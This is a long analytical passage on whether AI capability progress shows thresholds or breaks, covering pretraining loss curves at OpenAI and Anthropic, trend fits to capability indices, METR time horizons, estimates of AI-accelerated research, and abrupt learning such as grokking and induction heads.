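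A more charitable reading, and roughly Pachocki's view, is that pretraining creates abilities and post-training only brings them out. A loss threshold would then be the point below which reinforcement learning starts to work for a given kind of task. GPT-4 fits this account, since OpenAI's later reasoning models built on pretraining of about the same quality. To test it, a developer would have to give the same reinforcement learning to a closely spaced series of pretrained models and see whether the benefit appears suddenly, because a list of released models can't show that.

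Pachocki also concedes that equal drops in loss may not be equally important. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and nobody knows how much. If this floor is 0.60 for OpenAI's test text, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes 21% of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half. If the floor is 0.30, the figures are 12% and 17%. So even without a threshold, abilities could arrive faster per hundredth of a point as loss approaches the floor.

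### The break of February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated a sevenfold acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The full set covers 13 models, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, but they left the unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards. 机器之心 reports that their range for the acceleration is roughly 4 to 10 times, and that they found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

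The ratio depends heavily on how one describes the earlier period. The slow trend of 0.022 a year was mostly one early drop followed by a plateau. At that rate, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, but it fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Two years after GPT-4, o3's loss was still within about 0.01 of GPT-4's, though GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, was an exception at 0.876. The early drop works out at 0.08 a year if GPT-3.5 dates from its first version in March 2022, and 0.28 a year if it dates from the launch of ChatGPT that November. The pace since February 2026 lies between these two rates, so it looks more like a return to an earlier pace than something new.

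In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation along these lines. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated improvements and then scaled up quickly with its existing computing power. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis, which other explanations have to beat. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, an average of 0.04 a year. If the recent faster fall comes from a backlog of improvements, the rate should drop back towards that average once OpenAI has used the backlog up.

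Anthropic's losses support an explanation specific to OpenAI. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so the values can't be compared, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that the shapes of the curves can. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026, though the figures it gives show a much smaller change than OpenAI's. Loss fell by 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250). It then fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, only about double the earlier rate, to the best internal model in November. These figures include no model between February 2025 and April 2026, so they could miss a steepening that began before April. Still, if models everywhere had reached some critical point in early 2026, Anthropic's curve would probably show a much larger break.

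The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be a measurement artefact. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, links to a post by Ord and gives a specific version of the concern. OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code. A model that sees more code will predict code better even if it improves at nothing else. Similarly, Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss on a fixed text because the models had learned from different data.

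Ivanov's own study measured the losses of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only text newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and the choice between them hardly affected the study's main result. This makes the concern less pressing, but OpenAI's training data may have changed in 2026 in ways that the open models' did not. Only OpenAI can settle the question, by scoring the same OpenAI models on new text that isn't code.

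A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the scores. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. If a model's log-probabilities for a passage add up to −900 and the old tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If the new one splits it into 950 larger tokens, the loss is about 0.95, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this. A change in 2024 can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the plateau look flatter than it was.

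Mowshowitz doubts that the whole shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. All the models are tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them and largely cancels out in a comparison. The bigger risk is that the sample represents only one kind of text. So the break is probably real, though its size is uncertain, and a change in OpenAI's inputs explains it well enough. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

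### Equal losses, unequal abilities

Kaplan's strongest evidence against relying on loss alone consists mostly of OpenAI's own models. Faisal and 机器之心 both report these figures, with slight differences in rounding:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Loss alone does not determine a model's abilities. The first three models have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, but it scores 12 points below o3. The pattern is similar but smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

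Loss still matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both models without reasoning training, which makes them the fairest pair in the table, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Ivanov estimated the separate contributions with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study fitted a formula in which a model's score on the public capabilities index depends on its loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and on its release date:

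score = a + b × loss + c × date

Newer models gained an estimated 6.9 points a year at the same loss (this is c in the formula), with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over this period, so about half of the progress came with no improvement in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. The date in the formula also stands for every other change, including post-training and longer reasoning when models are used, so the estimate doesn't separate their effects.

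A phase transition could still exist, but describing it would take at least two control parameters, such as loss and the amount of post-training. Water boils at 100°C at sea level but at about 90°C at an altitude of 3,000 metres, where the pressure is lower. Similarly, an ability might appear at a loss of 0.90 with heavy reinforcement learning but only at 0.80 with little. Anyone who claims a threshold in loss has to hold post-training constant while loss varies, and ideally map how the threshold moves when post-training changes, but the published comparisons between releases do neither.

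Loss can also change without a matching change in ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. The paper's more realistic examples are training objectives other than predicting the next token and odd changes to the tokenizer. Kaplan adds the way a developer lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of pretraining. Kaplan and the paper are both concerned with companies gaming a limit, but innocent changes of this kind would also move a model sideways on the graph, so that its ability would seem to have appeared at an unusually high loss.

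### Thresholds in controlled experiments

The best evidence for loss thresholds comes from a 2024 experiment by Du and colleagues, which avoided these problems. They trained all their models on the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture, and tested them before any reinforcement learning. The models' exam scores began to rise once their loss fell to about 2.2, even under a continuous measure. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more text. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size. Their threshold of 2.2 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.80, because the two losses were measured on different texts, and code is easier to predict than most prose.

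Kaplan's figures are consistent with this result. Du and colleagues varied loss and kept the training method fixed, while OpenAI changed the method between GPT-4o and o3 and left loss almost unchanged. The later evidence rules out using a threshold from one training recipe as a general law.

It is also unclear what the threshold at 2.2 reflects. On a similar test, Zhao and colleagues traced a split between training runs mainly to whether the model had relearned the multiple-choice format, and a similar effect could have contributed to the upturn that Du and colleagues saw. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' benchmark scores with how well they compress text, which amounts to how well they predict it, and found a more gradual, nearly linear relation. The two results are compatible, because an average over many benchmarks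 can rise steadily even if some of the individual scores are flat at first, and the flat stretch won't appear in the data if the models tested are already past it.

By a physicist's standard, the agreement between model sizes is evidence against a phase transition in loss. If loss is the control parameter and the number of parameters is the system size, a phase transition would produce a sharper upturn in larger models. The largest model in this experiment had 21 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the curves lay almost on top of one another, as they would in a crossover.

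But loss may be the wrong quantity for this test, because an experimenter can't set it the way one sets a temperature. Loss and exam score are both results of training, and plotting one against the other can hide a transition in both. In the magnet described earlier, the energy per spin is −m²/2 in suitable units, where m is the magnetisation. The graph of m against temperature has a corner at the critical point, but the graph of m against energy is the smooth curve m = √(−2 × energy), and every temperature above the critical one corresponds to the single point where both are zero. A model's loss and exam score could also both change abruptly at some amount of training data and still form a smooth curve when plotted against each other. To rule that out, researchers need to plot each against something they control, such as the number of training tokens per parameter.

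## Testing whether the trend across model releases broke

Plotting scores against release dates can help show whether the pace of progress changed, but not what caused a jump. If a new model scores about what the old trend predicted, the pace hasn't changed, even if the model looks impressive. If it scores well above the trend, the pace may have changed, and the next steps are to rule out chance and see whether later models stay above the old trend line.

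### Lines, steps, bends and curves

A trend in a capability index can have several shapes. Write t for the date and T for the date of a possible break.

- A straight line, a + bt, rises at a constant rate b.
- A step keeps the same rate but lifts every score after T by a fixed amount, as a move to a larger class of model might.
- A bend changes the rate at T and leaves no gap between the two pieces. A lasting improvement in research methods could produce one.
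- A curve, such as a + bt + ct², speeds up gradually and has no T.

The usual way to fit any of these is least squares. It picks the constants that make S, the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, as small as possible. Extra constants nearly always make S smaller, even if they only follow noise, so statisticians charge for them. A common charge is the Bayesian information criterion:

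BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, k is the number of constants, and a lower score is better. With 18 models, an extra constant improves the score only if it cuts S by more than about 15%.

Epoch AI's public scores provide an example. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 18 models held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when they came out. The table gives least-squares fits to their scores. If a fit includes a break, the break is at 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

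| Shape | Constants | Typical error (ECI points) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3.0 | 45.8 |
| Step | 3 | 2.7 | 44.6 |
| Bend | 3 | 2.2 | 37.9 |
| Curve | 3 | 2.2 | 37.5 |
| Step and new slope | 4 | 1.0 | 12.8 |

Two lines with a step between them fit far better than the alternatives. The bend and the curve fit almost equally well, so comparing only those two wouldn't show whether progress sped up at a particular moment or gradually.

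The date of a break is much less certain than its existence. Fitting the date as well puts the bend in March 2024 or earlier and lowers the BIC to about 21, even with the date counted as a fourth constant. But this is poor evidence that anything happened in early 2024. The two pieces of a bend have to meet, so the fit can only follow the sudden rise of September 2024 by starting to climb too soon. And because no model beat GPT-4 until February 2024, a bend at any time in the preceding eleven months fits about equally well. Epoch AI's first analysis of the question, which used data going back to 2022, put a bend in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 to 15 points a year. That date may fall five months before the first reasoning model because the two pieces had to meet there too.

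Choosing the break date after seeing the data makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an analyst tries ten dates, using a test that wrongly finds a break 5% of the time. If the ten tests were independent, at least one would find a break about 40% of the time in a trend that never changed. Tests on neighbouring dates overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. One remedy is to simulate thousands of histories from a straight line with realistic noise, run the same search on each, and count how often the best break is at least as strong as the one found in the real data.

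The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of 3 points equals about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace, so a single model a few points above the trend line is weak evidence of a break. The errors are also correlated, because one calculation estimates all the models and benchmarks together. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculates the index on 500 resampled versions of the data and fits the trend to each.

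### What Epoch AI found

A curve that fits past data well can still predict badly, so Epoch AI's April 2026 report compared eight trend shapes by how well they forecast. The shapes ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each shape to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the shapes mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. They also dropped data points one at a time to see whether a different shape then forecast best.

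Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but couldn't determine its exact path. The result held when Epoch AI used only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it corrected for the number of releases.

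On the fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. If reasoning models had brought a change in generalisation across all domains, it should have appeared in WeirdML. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

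The rates of 14 and 6 points a year come from Epoch AI's later analysis, which used data up to 1 September 2026 and fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024 the lines were at about 137.3 and 132.6 respectively, so the step was nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.

Sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning gives better evidence about the cause than sorting them by release date. Companies released both types for several months, and the non-reasoning models stayed near the slower trend line. GPT-4.5 scored 5 points below o1 although it came out two months later. A change that affected all models at the same time would have raised scores in both groups. But Epoch AI warns that the division isn't clean, because developers were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute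 on each answer. Any of these could have contributed to the faster pace, and all of them are changes in how developers trained or ran the models.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's internal index, AECI, appeared to show another break. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line. At that rate, 5.8 points is 0.43 years of progress, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

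Anthropic also calculated how much steeper the trend had become, and the result depended heavily on where it put the bend. The new slope was 1.86 times the old one with the bend at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times with the bend at Opus 4.6.

Most of the difference arises because a later bend leaves less time for the same gain above the old line. Suppose that the model at the bend lies exactly on the old line and that Mythos Preview alone sets the new slope. Mythos Preview came out 134 days after Opus 4.5, when the old line would have risen by 5.0 points, and it scored 5.8 points above that line. A bend at Opus 4.5 therefore makes the new slope (5.0 + 5.8)/5.0, or 2.2 times the old one. Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, and the old line would have risen by 2.3 points in that time, so the same calculation gives 3.6. Over 61 days, an error of one point in Mythos Preview's score changes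 the estimated slope by 6 points a year. Neither ratio is much help in predicting the pace of future progress.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and scored about 1.0 point above the old line, well within the usual scatter. If everything Anthropic trained had become five months better, Opus 4.7 should have been further above the line. Its score fits the explanation that the jump came from model size. Mythos is a larger class than Opus, and a developer that starts training a larger class gets a one-off gain on top of its normal progress. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. But Opus 4.7 can't settle the matter, because a smaller model's score is weak evidence of how fast the largest class is improving.

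Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that being able to make good use of that size again was itself a kind of break. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time hadn't helped significantly, but Anthropic withheld the details.

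The choice of benchmarks could also have contributed. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (long jobs that a model does with tools) than the public index, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end. A model that improved mostly at agentic work would then gain more on AECI than on the public index.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale to compare Mythos Preview with other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, the comparison showed that Claude models had gone from clearly behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead, while the best score in the industry had stayed close to its trend. Todd puts the converted score at about 161. Epoch AI's later trend line for reasoning models was at 159.5 on the day of the announcement, with a 90% prediction band from about 157 to 164,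 so a score of 161 would have been unremarkable.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned whether this comparison was meaningful. The conversion assumes that Mythos Preview's strengths are spread across the two sets of benchmarks in the same way as those of earlier models. Todd had also heard that Anthropic mistakenly gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the score of 130 that belonged to the original June version. Epoch AI scores the October version at 134.3 and GPT-5 at 150. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, its scale stretched a gap of 15.7 points to 20 and exaggerated every difference by about 27%. Converting to Epoch's public scale would then shrink the surplus from 5.8 points to about 4.6, but it would shrink the yearly slope by the same proportion, so the lead would still be five months.

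Public scores support part of Naam's account. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 was 4 points behind OpenAI's o3, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took the record by 0.8 points, a lead much smaller than the uncertainty. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison but argues that Claude should be judged against earlier Claude models, which had the same relative weaknesses on these tests. In other words, a company can speed up while the industry's best score stays on trend, because for a while the company is catching up with the leader.

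People also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability had jumped. Mowshowitz quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who saw mostly continuous improvement and noted that scores on the Cybench security puzzles had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Results from the UK AI Security Institute looked more dramatic, with Mythos Preview becoming the first model to complete every step of a test called The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. But full completions can't be used to test for a break, because every earlier model had zero. The institute's capture-the-flag puzzles had the opposite problem, since older models already scored above 90%.

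### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids some of the arguments about units because it measures tasks by how long they take people. It grows exponentially, so analysts plot its logarithm, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. After METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about 10 times a year, a doubling time of less than four months. Before 2024, growth was about 3 times a year, a doubling time of seven or eight months. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending and couldn't keep expanding so quickly.

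The longest time horizons are also the hardest to measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too low.

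That result is weaker evidence of a break than it seems. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model could do most of the others. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from 5 hours, it would have reached 6.4 hours. At the faster rate of 10 times a year, it would have reached about 8. Both figures lie inside the interval, so we can't tell from this one model whether the horizon was following the old trend or the new one, let alone whether it had accelerated further. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in the set took only 30.

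METR published a new version in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still warn that measurement is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A steady exponential is a straight line on METR's graph, so progress on the checkable tasks was fast but showed no sign of a jump. As in Epoch AI's finding on WeirdML, the speed-up is clearest where developers can train against an automatic check.

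### A faster pace at Anthropic

A single model above the trend line could be a fluke or a one-time jump, and only later models can show whether the slope has changed. Anthropic had several later models by autumn 2026. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

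Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise but not for the analyst's choices, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it.

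The result can depend heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single step at Mythos and no change in slope afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, and including them raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, adding internal models only at the recent end of a graph can make the trend look steeper than it is, because an internal model is usually scored before a public version would have come out.

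The trend may have both jumped and changed slope. METR's graph shows a change of slope but no jump, with a recent trend of about 29 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws it with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and finds that this matches the data well. Allowing for a jump means that less of the improvement has to come from the steeper slope. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay also says that the whole pattern could be noise, given the size of the error bars, or that indices like this may tend to produce straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to new models.

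The cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is still disputed. METR guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors influenced its start in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Most of the supporting evidence is redacted.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what METR's estimate would require. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times, to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find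 and arrives at roughly ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported informally. In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated that AI multiplied labour productivity by only 1.6, and Todd calculated from this that overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. AI assistance is therefore a poor explanation for Mythos Preview but a plausible one for later models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's had a single speed-up of about the same factor in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. The public scores fit this timing. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year on the ECI between Claude 3 Opus in February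 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5. These scores fit METR's explanation equally well, since it also puts the change in late 2025. But the two explanations imply different future trends, because a one-off improvement in training would lead to a new steady pace, while AI that speeds up AI research should keep increasing the pace.

Epoch AI's public scores can show whether the whole frontier has sped up again. In its data up to 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released in June, was the latest model to set a record. It scored half a point above the trend line for reasoning models, so the industry's best score was still on trend, even though Anthropic's own models had been improving faster.

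Epoch AI also extended the trend line to the end of the year, so later models can be compared with it. The predicted score for 12 November 2026 is 168.0, with a 90% band from 164.5 to 174.1. A model that scored 174 on that date would be 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead, but still just inside the band. Even if the pace hadn't changed, about one new record in twenty would land above the band. Several high scores in a row would be much better evidence of faster progress at the frontier than a single one, and would also show whether the slope had changed again or scores had only jumped once.

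### What a break can establish

A break that passes these tests shows that the pace of progress changed. The September 2024 break passes most of them: it appears on several measures, it improves forecasts, and it separates models by how developers trained them. The evidence for a second break, at Anthropic from late 2025, is good but rests partly on data that outsiders can't check.

Neither is evidence of a phase transition on its own, because a phase transition is a sharp response to a small change in one condition, and the inputs to these models changed a great deal. Between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning and let the model reason before answering. Anthropic moved to a larger class of model. Even if ability had responded in proportion to these inputs, with no threshold, the graph of ability against time would still have a step or a bend.

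The time between releases also limits how well a graph can show the speed of a change. The 18 record-setting models came out about ten weeks apart on average, so a change that took two months would leave the same gap between two points as one that happened overnight.

The hyperbola in Epoch AI's comparison rises without limit as it approaches a certain date, so on a graph it can look like a critical point in physics. But progress could follow such a curve for a time if AI speeds up AI research and better AI speeds it up further. This feedback occurs between successive models, as each helps to build the next, and does not require a sudden change in how any single model learns or generalises. To find such a change, researchers have to look inside the training runs, though they can use a break in the trend to choose which runs to examine first.

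## Looking for abrupt learning inside and across training runs

The clearest jumps inside training runs come from networks small enough for researchers to work out how they solve a problem. In the best-understood case, performance jumped only after the network had developed most of its method for solving the problem.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks of about 400,000 parameters to complete tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. For division modulo 97, one network trained on half of the table's entries. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn the rule only from the pattern of answers. It memorised its half within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to approach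 100%, a delayed rise called grokking.

The usual graph has a logarithmic axis, which makes the rise look more sudden than it was. On a linear axis, the climb from the first signs of generalisation to near-perfect accuracy would fill most of the run.

The delay also depends on how much of the table the network sees. On another table, when the share was between 25% and 30%, lowering it by one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes that time five to eight times as long. If every run stopped at the same step, networks would fail to generalise below some threshold share of data, but longer runs would move that threshold.

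Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs added numbers modulo 113. It turned each number n into an angle, 2πkn/113 for some whole number k. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which wrap around the circle just as the numbers wrap around at 113. To choose an answer c to a + b, the network in effect computed

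cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is right. With a single k, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network therefore combined five values of k, whose waves reinforce one another only at the correct answer. When the team deleted these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. When it deleted all the others, performance improved slightly.

Because the team knew the method, they could track how it developed during training. They measured the loss after deleting everything except the five frequencies, which shows how well the general method would work alone. They also measured the loss after deleting only those five, which shows how well the network could do without the method. Both losses changed steadily before accuracy on unseen sums rose.

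Nanda and colleagues divide training into three stages. The network memorises the examples, then builds the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally loses the memorised answers through weight decay, a constant pull on all the weights towards zero. Accuracy jumps in the last stage, when the general method already exists. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised solution had spoiled the general method's answers until then. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also attributes the final stage to weight decay, which prunes the frequencies the network doesn't need.

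A jump in generalisation can therefore come from a gradual change in mechanism. But this helps little with forecasting, because the team could define its measures only after it had worked out the method the model ended up with. Nobody can yet work out how a frontier model proves theorems.

Weight decay can't explain every case either. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without it or similar regularisation, but Power and colleagues used none in their example with the longest delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and language and removed it from arithmetic, so the delay depends on the training set-up as well as the task. Grokking is most likely when a network sees a small set of examples many times. Frontier models see most of their pretraining text only a few times, which makes a long period of pure memorisation less likely.

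### Induction heads

The best-studied jump in language models involves induction heads, a type of attention head that completes repeated pairs. Attention heads are the units within an attention layer that select which earlier tokens to use. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text and the model reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Dalloway" and makes the model more likely to predict it. Olsson and colleagues found an abrupt gain in in-context learning early in training and argued that induction heads are its main cause.

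Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked when the heads form. They measured how much attention a head pays to the right earlier token, which is a continuous score, and it rose abruptly. The accuracy of the model's predictions jumped slightly later. The number of training updates before the rise followed a simple formula:

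updates = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the number of text passages per update and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages, it gives about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. Model size had no detectable effect between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and repeating six of the set-ups with three seeds gave similar times. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers are updates multiplied by B × C, which varied enormously between runs.

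An abrupt change can be predictable, but predictability alone doesn't make it a phase transition. Aoyama and colleagues found that the rise was slower when passages had fewer repeated pairs, and that no induction heads formed when passages were 16 tokens or shorter. They also trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a word recurred and how reliably the same word followed it. A smooth S-curve fit the strength of the resulting heads well, as it would for a crossover.

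Induction heads are also a poor explanation for a jump between two frontier models. They form within the first few billion tokens of training, and frontier models train on trillions, so both models would have had them almost from the start.

### Later jumps, and jumps that reverse

Abrupt changes also occur later in training. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) examined Pythia, a set of open language models whose developers trained each of several sizes with ten seeds and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. One task was to finish copying a string of numbers. In one model with 410 million parameters, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Runs with other seeds learned the task at other times, and some never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

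To find the cause, the researchers copied attention patterns from a checkpoint after the jump into one from before it. Copying the patterns of just two heads recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the jump came from learning which tokens to attend to, and that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest. The score is a probability, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have caused the jump, but a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred would still look flat on this graph.

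The variation between seeds is puzzling because induction heads copy text, and they appeared when expected. It probably arises because the first induction heads form early, but copying long strings reliably requires further attention patterns, which form at different times in different runs.

The same study tested the explanation on artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern was known. In one, a model had to predict how a row of cells would change when each cell depended only on its neighbours. Longer rows made the fall in loss more abrupt and the wait before it much longer. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right cells, the wait disappeared. This comes close to testing whether a transition sharpens with size, but such a test would also need to measure how long the fall lasts, because a fall of constant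 duration looks more abrupt after a longer wait.

Some jumps reverse within a training run. Wen and colleagues built tests on which following a superficial pattern gives a different answer from using the proper method. In one test, the prompt contains arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the subtraction. OLMo3 32B, an open model with hundreds of published checkpoints, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Someone who tested only the last two of these three checkpoints would have mistaken the recovery for a new ability.

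Wen and colleagues checked the more mundane explanations:

- On ten ordinary tests with the same procedure, accuracy changed smoothly, so the procedure wasn't generally noisy.
- They compared the probabilities of the two answers directly, so the model couldn't fail merely by using the wrong format, and they tracked the gap between those probabilities as well as accuracy.
- One extra training step barely changed the results, even with a very high learning rate.
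- Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.
- The training text was in random order throughout, so no planned change in the data coincided with the swings.

These reversals don't fit a single lasting transition. The number of training tokens only increases, so if it is the control parameter, a model that has crossed the threshold should stay on the far side, as a cooling magnet stays magnetised. A small system close to a first-order transition can flip back and forth between two states, but these models would have had to stay close to the transition for a very long time, because the swings continued at 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for models of their size.

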